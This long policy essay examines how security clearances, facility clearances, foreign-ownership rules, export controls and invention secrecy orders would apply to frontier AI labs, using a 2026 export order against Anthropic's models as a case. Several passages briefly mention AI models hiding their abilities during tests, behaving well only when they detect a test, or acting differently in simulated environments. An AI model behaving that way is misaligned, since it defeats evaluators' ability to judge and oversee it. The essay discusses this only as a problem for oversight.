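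It is also unclear whether using a model counts as receiving it. A customer who uses Fable gets answers but not the model's weights. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could answer that foreign companies can train copies of a model on its answers. But people can also reverse-engineer compiled software with enough effort, and the rules on deemed exports do not cover it. Harvard Law Review accepts that access to the weights themselves is probably a release. The government's legal case was thus strongest against Anthropic's foreign researchers, who handle the weights, and much weaker against its customers.

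The government might need those same researchers. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an essay published three days after the order, that a control on the weights could keep out some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried officials. In the longer term, he expects such controls to make it very difficult for American labs to recruit the foreign researchers the country's lead depends on. The Council on Foreign Relations supports his first point, noting that some of the people who created and maintain these models are foreign nationals. Security experts told the Financial Times that this kind of repair takes weeks of research even without such obstacles.

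#### How the order ended

Anthropic sent a senior technical team to Washington that weekend. Two weeks later, Lutnick wrote that the talks had made significant progress and that the company could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models. His letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), expressly included deemed exports, so Anthropic's foreign employees could return to work on the models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the company had agreed to security commitments in exchange. Customers began to regain access on July 1.

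The order lasted 18 days, which is too short to measure any effect on hiring, but it alarmed other labs. The Financial Times reported, in a longer version of its article, that the industry had recently been working to ensure foreign researchers could keep working on the most advanced models. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff the company had argued forcefully to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026).

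#### Export control and classification

Classifying the models would have restricted access differently than the June order, which let American citizens and permanent residents keep working on them without any vetting. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* explains that the Anthropic researcher Andrej Karpathy was exempt because he has a green card, despite rumors to the contrary. If officials had lawfully classified the models, citizens would have needed clearances, and Karpathy could have received at most a limited access authorization. An export license, unlike a clearance, permits a transfer without establishing that anyone can be trusted with secrets.

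A lab cannot protect its foreign staff just by staying out of classified programs, because the Commerce Department excluded them with a letter. Classification would exclude more people but would usually take longer, because the government can classify most kinds of information only if it owns, produces or controls them. The episode also showed how hard it is to divide a lab by nationality at short notice. A lab that expected to hold classified information would have to separate its people and computers in advance.

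The order may have been so broad for a simpler reason. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to stop everyone from using Fable and knew that a ban on foreigners would force Anthropic to withdraw it. If so, they may have given little thought to the company's researchers. The order also shut out people who could have helped judge the risk. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that limits on foreign access exclude allied governments and foreign AI safety institutes, which weakens the evidence about what models can do. Britain's institute had been testing Fable's safeguards only weeks before the order.

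### Split teams and suspended clearances

Suppose eight researchers discover that a model can hide its abilities during tests, and officials lawfully classify the details. Five are citizens and eventually get clearances. They continue the work in an approved room, but the other three, who may have designed the key experiment, have to stop discussing it with them. If the team's manager is one of the three, she can still approve holidays and budgets but cannot read her team's results or judge whether they are right. Even a manager with a clearance could read them only if an official agreed that she had a need to know.

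Unclassified work would suffer too. The five with clearances would have to watch what they said in ordinary meetings, and the three without might repeat experiments that their colleagues already knew would fail. A foreign researcher choosing between two labs would have good reason to prefer the one where she could not be taken off her own project because of a discovery.

The government would also gain power over individual careers. When an agency suspends or revokes an employee's clearance, the company must immediately cut off that person's access to classified information. Even an unresolved alert from continuous vetting can stop someone from moving to a new program, and industry representatives have complained to DCSA that it gives them no reliable date for resolving these alerts. A lab in a dispute with the government might therefore worry that the employees who present its side could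 lose their clearances. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk when the June order arrived. That episode did not involve clearances, but a lab that relied on a few cleared employees would have little protection if officials suspended one of their clearances.

### A small cleared liaison team

The obvious way to limit the effect on hiring is to clear very few people. A lab of 1,000 researchers might choose ten citizens to receive warnings from intelligence agencies, deliver the company's reports and answer officials' questions. The other 990 could work as before, whatever their nationality. NISPOM's ban on reserves of cleared staff is another reason to keep the number small.

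This would work well for many disclosures. Uncleared staff can compile the lab's computing budget, count its incidents or measure how much code AI writes, and the liaison team can hand over the results. A warning from the NSA can often come with an unclassified summary for the engineers who have to act on it. Researchers without clearances, including foreign researchers, can also explain the lab's findings directly to cleared officials as long as the findings remain unclassified, because people don't need a clearance to describe their own unclassified work.

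The arrangement starts to fail when officials have to ask something classified in return. Imagine that a Canadian researcher has spent months showing that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. An intelligence agency has secret information about a foreign model and wants to know whether her method would work on it. The liaison team may hear the question but cannot repeat it to her. A limited access authorization would not help, because it excludes intelligence. The team could ask her a vaguer question, but her answer might depend on the details they left out. They could also learn her work well enough to answer for her, but that might take weeks, and they would still miss whatever she had never written down.

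If officials classified her findings too, she could not take part in further classified work on them, and the liaison team would have to defend experiments it had not run. Anthropic's response in June suggests that such conversations depend heavily on specialists. The company flew in senior technical staff to argue over whether a jailbreak was narrow or dangerous. A liaison team therefore limits the damage only while the lab's own research remains unclassified. It works well for receiving intelligence and delivering routine reports, but it is a poor substitute for the researchers when officials most need an explanation.

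### Who can judge the research in government

Officials who receive these disclosures also need clearances, and enough experience of AI research to tell a serious result from a minor one. The June order suggests that such people are scarce, or at least that they did not make the final decision. Commerce Department agencies had approved Fable, but the department restricted it after a report from Amazon. Amazon said that governments often ask its advice on security risks. Its researchers may well have been right to raise concerns, but Amazon also sells AI services, and a government that cannot check such a report itself has to decide which company to believe.

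Clearing existing experts would help only slowly. Recruits at CAISI would face the same investigations as everyone else. Foreign researchers, who make up much of the field, would mostly be ineligible. Labs can also pay the remaining candidates far more than the civil service can.

Labs have their own reasons to recruit from intelligence agencies. A former official with a current clearance can often start classified work without a new investigation. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA takes about two days to approve a vetted worker's move within the Defense Department, compared with 243 days for a new Top Secret clearance in industry. Former officials also know how agencies make decisions. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA, to its board in 2024.

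Such hires can staff a liaison team quickly, but most of them have never trained a frontier model, so they still depend on uncleared colleagues to explain the research. The government most needs to keep the people who do understand it. When one of them leaves an agency to present a lab's disclosures, the agency has one fewer person who can question those disclosures.

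## Clearing the company and its buildings

Before a lab's cleared employees can handle classified information at work, the government normally has to clear the lab too. Under NISPOM, DCSA would probably be the security agency for most labs, since it acts for the Defense Department and many civilian agencies. According to the Defense Department's introduction to the regulation, DCSA oversaw about 12,500 cleared headquarters, subsidiaries and branch offices in 2020, all working on classified contracts. The rules suit a lab that sells AI to the Pentagon but are a poor fit for one that only reports to a regulator.

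### From sponsor to inspection

A lab cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or an already cleared company must sponsor it by telling the security agency in writing that the lab needs classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement. If the Air Force hired a lab to adapt a model to Secret maintenance records, for example, its contracting office would sponsor the lab, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) would decide whether to clear it. The lab must be organized under American law, located in the United States and have a record of honest business dealings.

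The lab then names a facility security officer, an official to run its insider threat program, and a senior manager accountable for the whole arrangement. One employee may hold more than one of these posts. Each official needs a personnel clearance as high as the company's. A final Top Secret facility clearance would therefore take at least eight months at recent speeds, unless the lab appoints people who already have clearances. The agency can grant an interim one while the investigations continue.

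DCSA would also consider other people with power over the company, such as directors and majority owners. It can require them to get clearances or let the board formally exclude them. To exclude someone, the board must affirm that the person will have no access to classified information and holds no position from which they could harm the company's classified work.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, describes a company owned by the seven co-founders that will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the directors. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) might want every co-founder and trustee either cleared or excluded from classified access. The board could find it hard to affirm that excluded people with so much control could not affect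 classified work.

The lab also signs a security agreement with DCSA, promising to follow NISPOM and accept inspections. Either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice. Through its insider threat program, the lab must collect and report signs that an employee might leak or sabotage classified work. It must also train its cleared staff every year and tell the FBI about possible espionage or sabotage at any of its sites.

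Government inspectors decide how often to visit, may arrive unannounced and can examine any area under the lab's control. The lab must also inspect itself at least once a year. If it falls short, the agency can invalidate its clearance, which stops it from winning new classified contracts. The agency can also revoke the clearance, and the lab must then give up its classified material. These inspections would do little for AI oversight because they check how well a lab protects government secrets, not whether its safety reports are accurate.

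### A lab that only reports

NISPOM defines a classified contract broadly. A license, a grant or a cooperative research agreement with a federal laboratory can count if the company needs classified information to carry it out. A law requiring AI labs to report how much of their research is done by AI would not create that need, because a lab can count its own experiments without classified information. An agency therefore could not use such a law to justify sponsoring a lab for a facility clearance.

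Officials could still create a reason to sponsor a lab. If CAISI wanted to discuss classified test results with a lab, it could sign a testing agreement that required the lab to see them, and then sponsor it. A limited facility clearance under NISPOM might suit this case. It covers only the sponsoring agency's information, and only for one narrowly defined agreement or circumstance. The sponsor has to explain why the need is compelling and formally accept the risk. If the NSA later wanted to warn the same lab about a break-in, it would have to request another clearance.

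The Department of Homeland Security has a different route for sharing classified cyber warnings with companies that run critical infrastructure. The department can clear their employees and does much of the security officer's work itself. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends designating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, partly so that they receive more threat intelligence. That could make this route easier for labs to use, but the route exists to share cybersecurity information and would not obviously cover a discussion of whether a model deceives its testers.

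A disclosure channel built on contracts could also fail during a dispute. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reports that Anthropic's models were the first from a frontier lab in the Pentagon's classified work, through a partnership with the software company Palantir. The Pentagon and Anthropic then fell out over military uses of AI. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, to put AI on its classified networks. A channel that relied on those agreements would have left out Anthropic a month before the government restricted two of its models as a security risk.

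A regulator needs to be able to sponsor labs for facility clearances based on what their models can do, whether or not they sell to the government. Congress could allow this by making a reporting duty grounds for sponsorship. Until then, the simplest option for an occasional classified discussion is to clear a few lab employees individually and meet them in a government building, which keeps the arrangement outside the NISPOM system.

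### Foreign ownership, control or influence

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power to affect its management in a way that could expose classified information or disrupt classified work. The foreign interest does not have to have used that power. Every company seeking a facility clearance must fill in Standard Form 328, a certificate about its foreign ties. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program Management Operations* (2024), the department's order on facility clearances, goes through what the form covers:

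- foreign ownership of 5% or more of the company
- the company's own stakes of 10% or more in foreign businesses
- foreign nationals among its key managers, or managers who also work for foreign interests
- foreign power to choose or remove managers
- contracts with foreigners and debts to them
- income of 5% or more from one foreign source, or 30% or more from all foreign sources
- 10% or more of voting shares held in a way that hides the real owner

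A yes answer does not disqualify a company. The security agency considers all the ties together, along with the sensitivity of the information, the foreign country's record of espionage and its security agreements with the United States. A frontier lab could still have many ties to explain. Labs sell worldwide, so foreign customers could easily supply 30% of their income. After a company lists on the stock market, brokers usually hold most of its shares in their own names on behalf of investors, which could require a yes to the question about hidden owners. An Energy Department office may refuse to clear a company that cannot identify the foreign investors behind a fund that owns part of it.

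If a company has foreign ties other than ownership, the agency can ask it to end a loan, reduce its foreign income or separate the unit that does classified work. A lab would probably prefer to separate the unit, since turning away foreign customers could cost far more than a classified contract is worth.

Foreign ownership calls for stronger measures as the owner's power increases.

| Measure | When an agency may use it | What it requires |
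|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign owner cannot elect a director and has no right to a board seat | The board names the owner, certifies that it can be kept from classified information, and renews the certification every year |
| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | At least one cleared American with no ties to the owner joins the board |
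| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board, and cleared outside directors help oversee security |
| Proxy agreement | The owner controls the company | Cleared Americans exercise the owner's votes, but the owner keeps legal title to its shares |
| Voting trust | The owner controls the company | Cleared Americans take both the votes and legal title to the shares |

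Every arrangement except the board resolution also requires the board to have a permanent security committee, and officials meet with that committee at least once a year. The company may have to keep its email and networks separate from the owner's.

Under a special security agreement, a foreign owner can take part in running the business. The government therefore requires an extra approval, called a national interest determination, before the company can see the most sensitive material: Top Secret information, Restricted Data, compartmented intelligence, communications security information and special access programs. The agency that controls the material, such as the Energy Department for Restricted Data or the NSA for communications security, may also have to agree. Congress has exempted some companies from allied countries. Proxy agreements and voting trusts do not require this approval,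 because the owner gives up its role in management. A separate law generally bars companies controlled by a foreign government from contracts involving such material, unless the Secretary of Defense or Energy grants a waiver.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken large foreign investments. SoftBank, a Japanese company, became one of OpenAI's biggest investors in 2025, and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar invested in Anthropic the same year. The right measure would depend on the votes and board rights that came with these investments. A board resolution might be enough for OpenAI if SoftBank had no right to choose a director. If SoftBank had that right, DCSA would be more likely to ask for a security control agreement.

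Anthropic's voting structure should help it get a clearance, because the founders' votes and the trust's power to choose most directors would make it very hard for an outside investor to take control. Anthropic also issues shares with almost no voting rights, mainly to strategic business partners. A board resolution could probably resolve concerns about a small, passive stake, although officials might look more closely at the two funds because foreign governments own them.

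Frequent fundraising could cause a lab more trouble than any single investor. A cleared company must tell DCSA about negotiations that could reasonably lead to foreign control, and about significant changes to its answers on the form. It may keep its clearance while it negotiates a remedy in good faith, but DCSA can suspend new classified work if it sees a risk. A lab that raises money several times a year could have to explain its investors to DCSA almost continuously.

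### Secure rooms and networks

A lab with a facility clearance still needs separate approval of its safes, rooms and procedures from the security agency before it can keep classified documents. Some companies hold clearances only so that their staff can work at other cleared sites, and such a clearance might be enough for a small liaison team.

If the team needed compartmented intelligence at the lab, it would also need an accredited SCIF, which the lab could get only after accepting the security terms of a contract. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*, building a classified facility takes years, involves several government organizations, and often costs more than small companies and universities can afford. The government approves these facilities for particular customers and contracts, so a second agency may need its own agreement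 to use the same room.

Cost should matter less to a large lab. Mowshowitz's reading of the company's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. It is harder for a lab to shorten the wait for a secure room. If the room took two years to open, the models that officials wanted to discuss might have been replaced several times by then.

A lab must also appoint a cleared manager for any classified computer system on its premises, and a government official must authorize the system before anyone uses it. The Defense Department grades cloud services by Impact Level. Level 6 covers classified data, and Level 7 covers top secret and other highly sensitive data. The eight companies in the May agreements are supposed to offer AI at both levels, but DefenseScoop could not establish whether all of them had authorization yet.

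#### Examining a model without the internet

A reviewer can learn very little from a model's weights without running the model, so the secure facility needs specialized chips or a protected connection to a data center that has them. Someone must also bring in the weights, the software that runs them and any other code that software depends on. An engineer on an isolated network cannot download a missing component, so a repair that takes ten minutes at the lab could wait days for someone to check a file and carry it in.

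Isolation can also distort the results. Many AI systems search the web, run programs and hand tasks to other models. Without these tools, a system may seem less dangerous than the one the lab uses internally. Reviewers can simulate the internet, but a model might recognize the simulation and behave differently.

Source code is easier to move, but it loses much of its context. A reviewer in an isolated room could read the program meant to remove dangerous biology papers from the training data. To find out whether the lab ran it, the reviewer would need the lab's logs and perhaps a conversation with the engineer responsible.

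#### Shared classified workspaces

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that small companies and universities share classified rooms and networks. Under the proposal, Congress would order the Defense Department to set up a five-year pilot program within 180 days. Independent companies would run the workspaces, and the department would simplify the agreements that let several users work in one facility. In a survey of more than 800 companies that the federation cites, 44% called access to classified environments the greatest barrier to working with the government. Congress had backed the idea in two earlier laws, but little had come of it.

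Shared workspaces would help small outside evaluators more than frontier labs. A university team that tests models for cyberattack skills could discuss classified results without building its own facility, but it would still need a facility clearance, which requires a sponsor. The federation expects the pilot to cost the government nothing because the private market would pay for the rooms, so evaluators would probably have to pay rent. A shared network might also lack the computing power to run a frontier model, and one break-in could expose the work of several tenants.

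### How the Energy Department's rules differ

NISPOM sets the baseline for both departments, but the U.S. Department of Energy adds its own rules, partly because it protects nuclear material as well as documents.

| Subject | Defense Department | Energy Department |
|---|---|---|
| Binding document | Security agreement that either side can end on 30 days' notice | The contract itself |
| What the clearance covers | Access to classified information | Classified information, nuclear material, some hazardous material and valuable government property |
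| Storage | Separate approval of the company's safeguards | Registration as a "possessing" site, after an approved security plan and a survey in the previous six months |
| Interim clearance | At the agency's discretion | Unavailable to companies under FOCI or with foreign nationals as key managers |
| Penalties | Loss of the clearance | Loss of the clearance and possible civil fines |

The two systems overlap, because the Energy Department generally accepts another agency's final facility clearance. A lab with a Top Secret facility clearance from the Defense Department could use it to store Secret Restricted Data if its key managers also had Energy Department clearances. If the lab had only a Secret facility clearance, its staff could read such material at other sites but not store it at their own. The Energy Department does not accept interim or limited clearances from other agencies. A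 lab that CAISI had sponsored for a single testing agreement would therefore have to start again before it could discuss a classified nuclear test with Energy Department scientists.

The Energy Department's ban on interim clearances could affect AI labs more than traditional defense companies. If a lab had a foreign citizen in a key management post and DCSA agreed to exclude that person, the lab might begin classified work for the Defense Department on an interim clearance. It would have to wait for a final clearance to begin such work for the Energy Department.

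### Where reviewers should work

The Energy Department's national laboratories already run commercial AI models. According to CSIS, Los Alamos uses OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, and Congress has provided $150 million through 2026 for the national laboratories to develop AI models with industry. These projects are meant to speed up science, not to check OpenAI's claims about its models, but they show that a company can deliver a frontier model to a government computer, which is one of the things a reviewer would need.

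CSIS also warns that keeping valuable AI models beside nuclear research makes a national laboratory a more attractive target, and that every partner or cloud service that exchanges data with it gives attackers another way in. The weapons systems are on isolated networks, but much of the surrounding research is not. CSIS adds that if a foreign intelligence service broke in to steal an AI model, American officials might mistake the theft for preparation to attack nuclear systems and respond more forcefully. Reviewing AI companies' most capable unreleased models there would make the laboratory an even more valuable target.

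Reviewers could instead visit the lab's own offices or have the lab send its model to another government site.

| Location | Risk of a leak | Ability to check claims |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's offices | No new copy of the weights, but the lab's own security may be weak | Reviewers can see logs, internal tools and staff, though the lab may steer them |
| A government office or data center | A second copy of the weights, perhaps beside those of rival labs | Reviewers can test without the lab watching, but see only what it sends |
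| A national laboratory | A second copy on a guarded network that is also a prime target | Reviewers gain supercomputers and weapons experts, but also see only what the lab sends |

A lab's offices are the best place to check claims about how it uses AI internally. If a lab reports that AI does a quarter of its research, reviewers need to compare that figure with computing records, look at some of the projects and ask researchers whether people or AI did the work. They can do most of this without bringing in classified information, so foreign researchers could take part. Anthropic is willing to embed evaluators in the company, according to Mowshowitz. The main risks are that reviewers take commercial secrets to a future employer or become reluctant to criticize a lab they depend on for access.

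A government site is better for tests that the lab should not see. If engineers knew the questions in a classified test of biological weapons knowledge, they could train a model to refuse those questions without making it safer in general. Reviewers who control the computer can keep the questions secret and repeat the test as often as they like. But testing there requires a second copy of the weights, which must also be protected, so the site would have to be considerably more secure than the lab to justify the transfer.

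National laboratories make the most sense for tests that need both classified expertise and a lot of computing power, but their visiting rules could slow down civilian reviewers. For example, CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so before a cleared CAISI employee can see results that contain Restricted Data, a senior official at the site must verify the employee's clearance and record a finding that access will not endanger national security. The employee cannot carry classified notes home, so staff must review the notes and send any classified ones to an approved address, which CAISI would need to have.

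Reviewers could also split the work between the AI lab and a national laboratory. At the AI lab, they could compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, for the weights that employees use. Colleagues at the national laboratory could then compute the fingerprint of the copy they received. If the two matched, the government would know that it had tested the model that employees use. Reviewers would still have to go through the AI lab's computing records on site to find out whether it was keeping a better model.

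## When a lab's own information can be classified

Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information only if the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls it. Giving the government a document does not by itself meet this condition, and a training method that a lab invents in its own offices with its own money normally does not meet it either. The lab has a weaker case against classification if it did the work for the government or has received classified information. A different law applies if the lab files for a patent.

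### The conditions in the order

To classify a lab's information, officials must meet four conditions. The government must own or control the information, it must fall into one of eight subject categories, an authorized official must make the decision, and that official must be able to describe the expected damage.

The subject categories would rarely keep a lab's information from being classified, because most of what a regulator would want to know about frontier AI fits at least one of them. They include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". The damage test depends on judgment, and officials often disagree. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, it is not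 unusual for the State Department to approve a document for declassification and for the CIA to overrule it.

The order's ban on classifying basic scientific research is also narrow, because it covers only research with no clear relation to national security. It might protect a paper on why large neural networks learn general rules instead of memorizing their training data. It would give less protection to a method for making automated AI research cheaper, which is closer to engineering than to basic science. Officials who regard the American lead in AI as a security matter would also see a clear relation to national security. The lab therefore has to rely mainly on the condition about ownership and control.

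### Whether receiving a report counts as control

The order does not define control, but its implementing directive does. *Reporting and Definitions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines it as the authority of "the agency that originates information", or its successor, to regulate access to that information. A lab's report originates at the lab, so on the plain wording, an agency that merely receives the report does not control the information in it, even if the agency restricts access to its copy.

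An official who wanted to classify the report could still argue that the government owns the agency's copy. The directive defines federal records to include documents that agencies receive in the course of public business, and the order defines information to include documents as well as knowledge. The official might therefore be able to classify that copy. But owning a copy of a report is different from owning the invention it describes, and the lab would have a good case that its own knowledge remained unclassified.

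The official has a better argument under the words "produced by or for". If an agency pays a lab to study how far AI can automate research, the lab clearly produces the study for the government. It is less clear whether a report that the law requires a lab to file is also produced for the government. The lab writes it only because the government wants it, but the same is true of a tax return, and filing one does not turn a company's accounts into government information.

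Government grants can restrict how researchers publish and store their results. In 1980, the NSA reviewed grant proposals that the cryptographers Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest had sent to the National Science Foundation, and concluded that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that the foundation funded Adleman under new terms, which required him to submit any potentially classifiable results for its review and wait up to 60 days to publish them. If officials classified the results, he had to help secure his notes. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this language and negotiated a different version.

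The current order also requires contractors, licensees and grantees who believe they have produced something that needs classification to protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The order does not list labs that take no federal contract, license or grant.

### Research by a cleared company

Under NISPOM, if a lab with a facility clearance believes that research it does outside its classified contracts may need classification, it must protect the material as if it were already classified, mark it as awaiting a decision and submit it to an interested agency. The lab may also mark the material as proprietary, unless it developed the material from government information or from something it had already delivered to the government.

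NISPOM then sets two requirements for classifying the material. The material must incorporate classified information that the company had already received, and the government must at least partly own, produce or control it. The regulation does not join these requirements with "and" or "or", but each contains the word "must", so the natural reading is that both apply. The regulation does not mention the government acquiring a proprietary interest. Buying the rights to a method would presumably satisfy the ownership requirement, but if both requirements apply, officials still could not classify the method unless it incorporated classified information.

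Under this rule, a lab that has received classified briefings may be more exposed to classification than one that has only submitted reports, even though the executive order itself does not require that the work incorporate anything classified. The briefed lab may have to show that its staff kept classified information out of its research, whereas a lab that has never received any cannot have used it.

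Suppose the NSA tells a lab's cleared liaison team that a foreign competitor has had unusual success with a certain kind of training data. Months later, the lab's researchers try similar data and make a breakthrough. If someone on the liaison team steered them toward it, their paper arguably incorporates the secret, and the passage about the data would have to carry the same classification as the briefing. If the researchers thought of it themselves, the paper incorporates nothing classified, but the lab might need dated notes to prove the idea was theirs.

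A cleared lab's own employees would often decide such cases, because they can apply derivative classification without asking an official. Most classification is derivative. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites 49 million derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones in fiscal 2017, the last year with government-wide figures. An employee who was unsure whether an idea came from a briefing would have good reason to mark the document classified, since a needless marking usually gets the employee in less trouble than a leak.

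The lab could reduce this risk by keeping the liaison team away from research, but the team would then be even less able to explain that research to officials. The lab could also have a few employees cleared individually instead of clearing the whole company. NISPOM's rule on a contractor's own research would then not apply, but the employees would still have to protect any classified information they heard.

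### One training method in four documents

A hypothetical lab with no clearance and no government funding discovers a training method that cuts the cost of an automated research project from $10 million to $1 million. Its researchers describe the method in a draft paper in March. In May, the lab reports the discovery to an agency under a reporting law. In July, the agency writes an assessment that combines the report with intelligence about a foreign competitor. The agency then gets two of the lab's employees cleared and shows them the assessment, and they help revise the draft paper.

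| Document | Can officials classify it? | Ground | What the lab may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| March draft | No | The government does not own, produce or control it | Publish it and use the method |
| May report | Probably not | Officials would have to argue that the lab produced it for the government | Use the method and publish the March draft |
| July assessment | Yes | The government produced it, and it contains intelligence | Publish the March draft, but not the assessment |
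| Revised paper | Only the parts that draw on the assessment | They restate classified information | Publish the rest, or return to the March draft |

Sending the May report does not change the status of the March draft. The lab can still discuss the method with its foreign researchers and build it into its products, unless another law prevents this, such as the export controls the government used against Anthropic in June 2026.

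The May report would be easier to classify if the agency had commissioned it, because officials could then say that the lab produced it for the government. They might classify the lab's answers to the agency's questions, such as how quickly a foreign company could copy the method. They would have a weaker case for classifying the method itself, which the lab had already described in a paper written for its own purposes. Attaching the paper's dated draft to the report would help the lab prove that the paper came first.

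The July assessment might conclude that the foreign competitor has enough computing power to automate most of its research within a year if it learns the method. Officials could classify that conclusion because it could reveal what American intelligence agencies know. But Executive Order 13526 requires them to mark which portions of a document are classified and which are not. A paragraph that only summarizes the lab's report should therefore remain unclassified.

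#### Classification by compilation

The agency might be able to classify its assessment even if the assessment contained no intelligence. Suppose it compared the lab's report with unclassified reports from two competitors and found that all three had discovered the method within a month of each other, but only one had protected it well enough to keep out foreign spies. Under the rule on compilations, officials could classify the comparison if disclosing it could damage national security. Each lab could still publish its own discovery, because only the comparison would be classified.

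The agency produces such a comparison itself, so the comparison meets the condition about ownership and control. If a lab compiled its own unclassified results for its own managers, the compilation might reveal something just as sensitive, but it would still belong to the lab.

#### Classification after a public request

A journalist might ask for the May report under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. The order allows officials to classify previously undisclosed information after receiving such a request, but only document by document and with the involvement of the agency's head, deputy head or senior official for classified information. The usual conditions for classification still apply, so the request would not make an ineligible report eligible. The agency could withhold trade secrets in the report without classifying them.

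### Challenging a decision

People who lawfully hold classified information may challenge its classification if they believe in good faith that it is improper. Under the order, officials should encourage these challenges, must give them an impartial review and may not punish people for making them. If the agency rejects a challenge, the person who made it can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of officials from several agencies.

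A cleared lab would first ask the agency responsible for its contract to correct the classification. If that failed, NISPOM would require a formal written challenge that identified the information, explained the objection and recommended a remedy. The lab could ask its security agency for help if it had no written answer after 60 days, and could go to the panel if it had no response after 120, by which time a competitor might have discovered the same thing. Until the challenge was resolved, the lab would have to protect the information at the assigned level or the proposed one, whichever was higher.

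A lab with no cleared staff could not use this procedure, because the order reserves it for people with authorized access. The researchers who wrote a report could therefore be unable to challenge its classification. The lab could instead request a mandatory declassification review, in which an agency considers whether particular information still needs to be secret, and could appeal the result to the panel.

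The panel can overrule an agency, but the agency's head may then appeal to the president, and the information stays classified in the meantime. The panel will not hear a case while a lawsuit on the same issue is pending, or if it or a court has reviewed the information in the past two years. The order creates no rights that a court can enforce against the government, so if the lab sued, it would have to rely on another law or the Constitution.

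### Patent applications and the Invention Secrecy Act

A patent application is the clearest case in which submitting information can lead to secrecy. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made permanent a system the United States had used during the two world wars. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* deals separately with inventions in which the government has a property interest and those in which it has none. A private lab can therefore receive a secrecy order for work it owns entirely.

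Patent Office staff use a list of sensitive technologies to decide which applications to send to defense and other agencies (Nestor, 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). If the head of an agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). A Patent Office official quoted in Inventors Digest's *Top Secret Patents* knew of no case in which the office had rejected an agency's recommendation.

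A lab cannot check whether its training methods are on the current list, because the list is classified. The government has released a 1971 version, which includes chemical weapons but also solar generators and inflatable boats. It also released a 2009 version, but blacked out almost everything except broad headings such as "Vehicles". Nestor doubts that this much secrecy is necessary, since Britain released a similar list from 2008 with few redactions.

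#### George Davida's encryption device

In October 1977, the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee applied through an affiliated foundation for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the university. Six months later, the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the device's principles secret from everyone except federal agents, or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Wallerstein writes that the office did not justify the order, specify how long it would last or explain whether Davida could appeal.

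*Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (Bremer, 1978) includes a copy of what appears to be the same order. The letter, written by a patent lawyer for a University of Wisconsin foundation, does not name the invention. The order forbade the applicant to disclose the invention to anyone who did not already know about it, including the applicant's own employees. It also covered any other patent application containing a significant part of the same material.

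The applicant had to warn everyone who already knew about the invention, except people abroad and foreign nationals in the United States. The applicant had to conceal the order from those people and report their names and addresses to the Patent Office. An AI lab that received an order with this wording would have to report its foreign researchers without telling them why. A permit attached to the order let the applicant tell officials, as well as a minimum number of trusted colleagues who were developing the invention for the government.

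The Patent Office withdrew Davida's order in June 1978, after widely reported protests. According to Bremer, the foundation had not used the formal procedure for contesting the order, and other steps by the university's administration had apparently persuaded the officials who requested it. Three engineers in Seattle had received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell, and the government lifted theirs that October. According to a declassified NSA history quoted in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021), the agency's director, Bobby Inman, had decided to "err on the side of national security" in requesting the engineers' order.

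The two cases suggest that public pressure can work, but a lab under a secrecy order would find it hard to build public support without describing the invention. Davida became a prominent critic of secrecy and was the only member of a national study group to oppose voluntary NSA review of cryptography papers.

#### How often the government uses secrecy orders

Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* compiles Patent Office figures for fiscal years 2020 to 2024. They show a sharp rise in new secrecy orders, but few on private inventors.

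| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | Orders withdrawn | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

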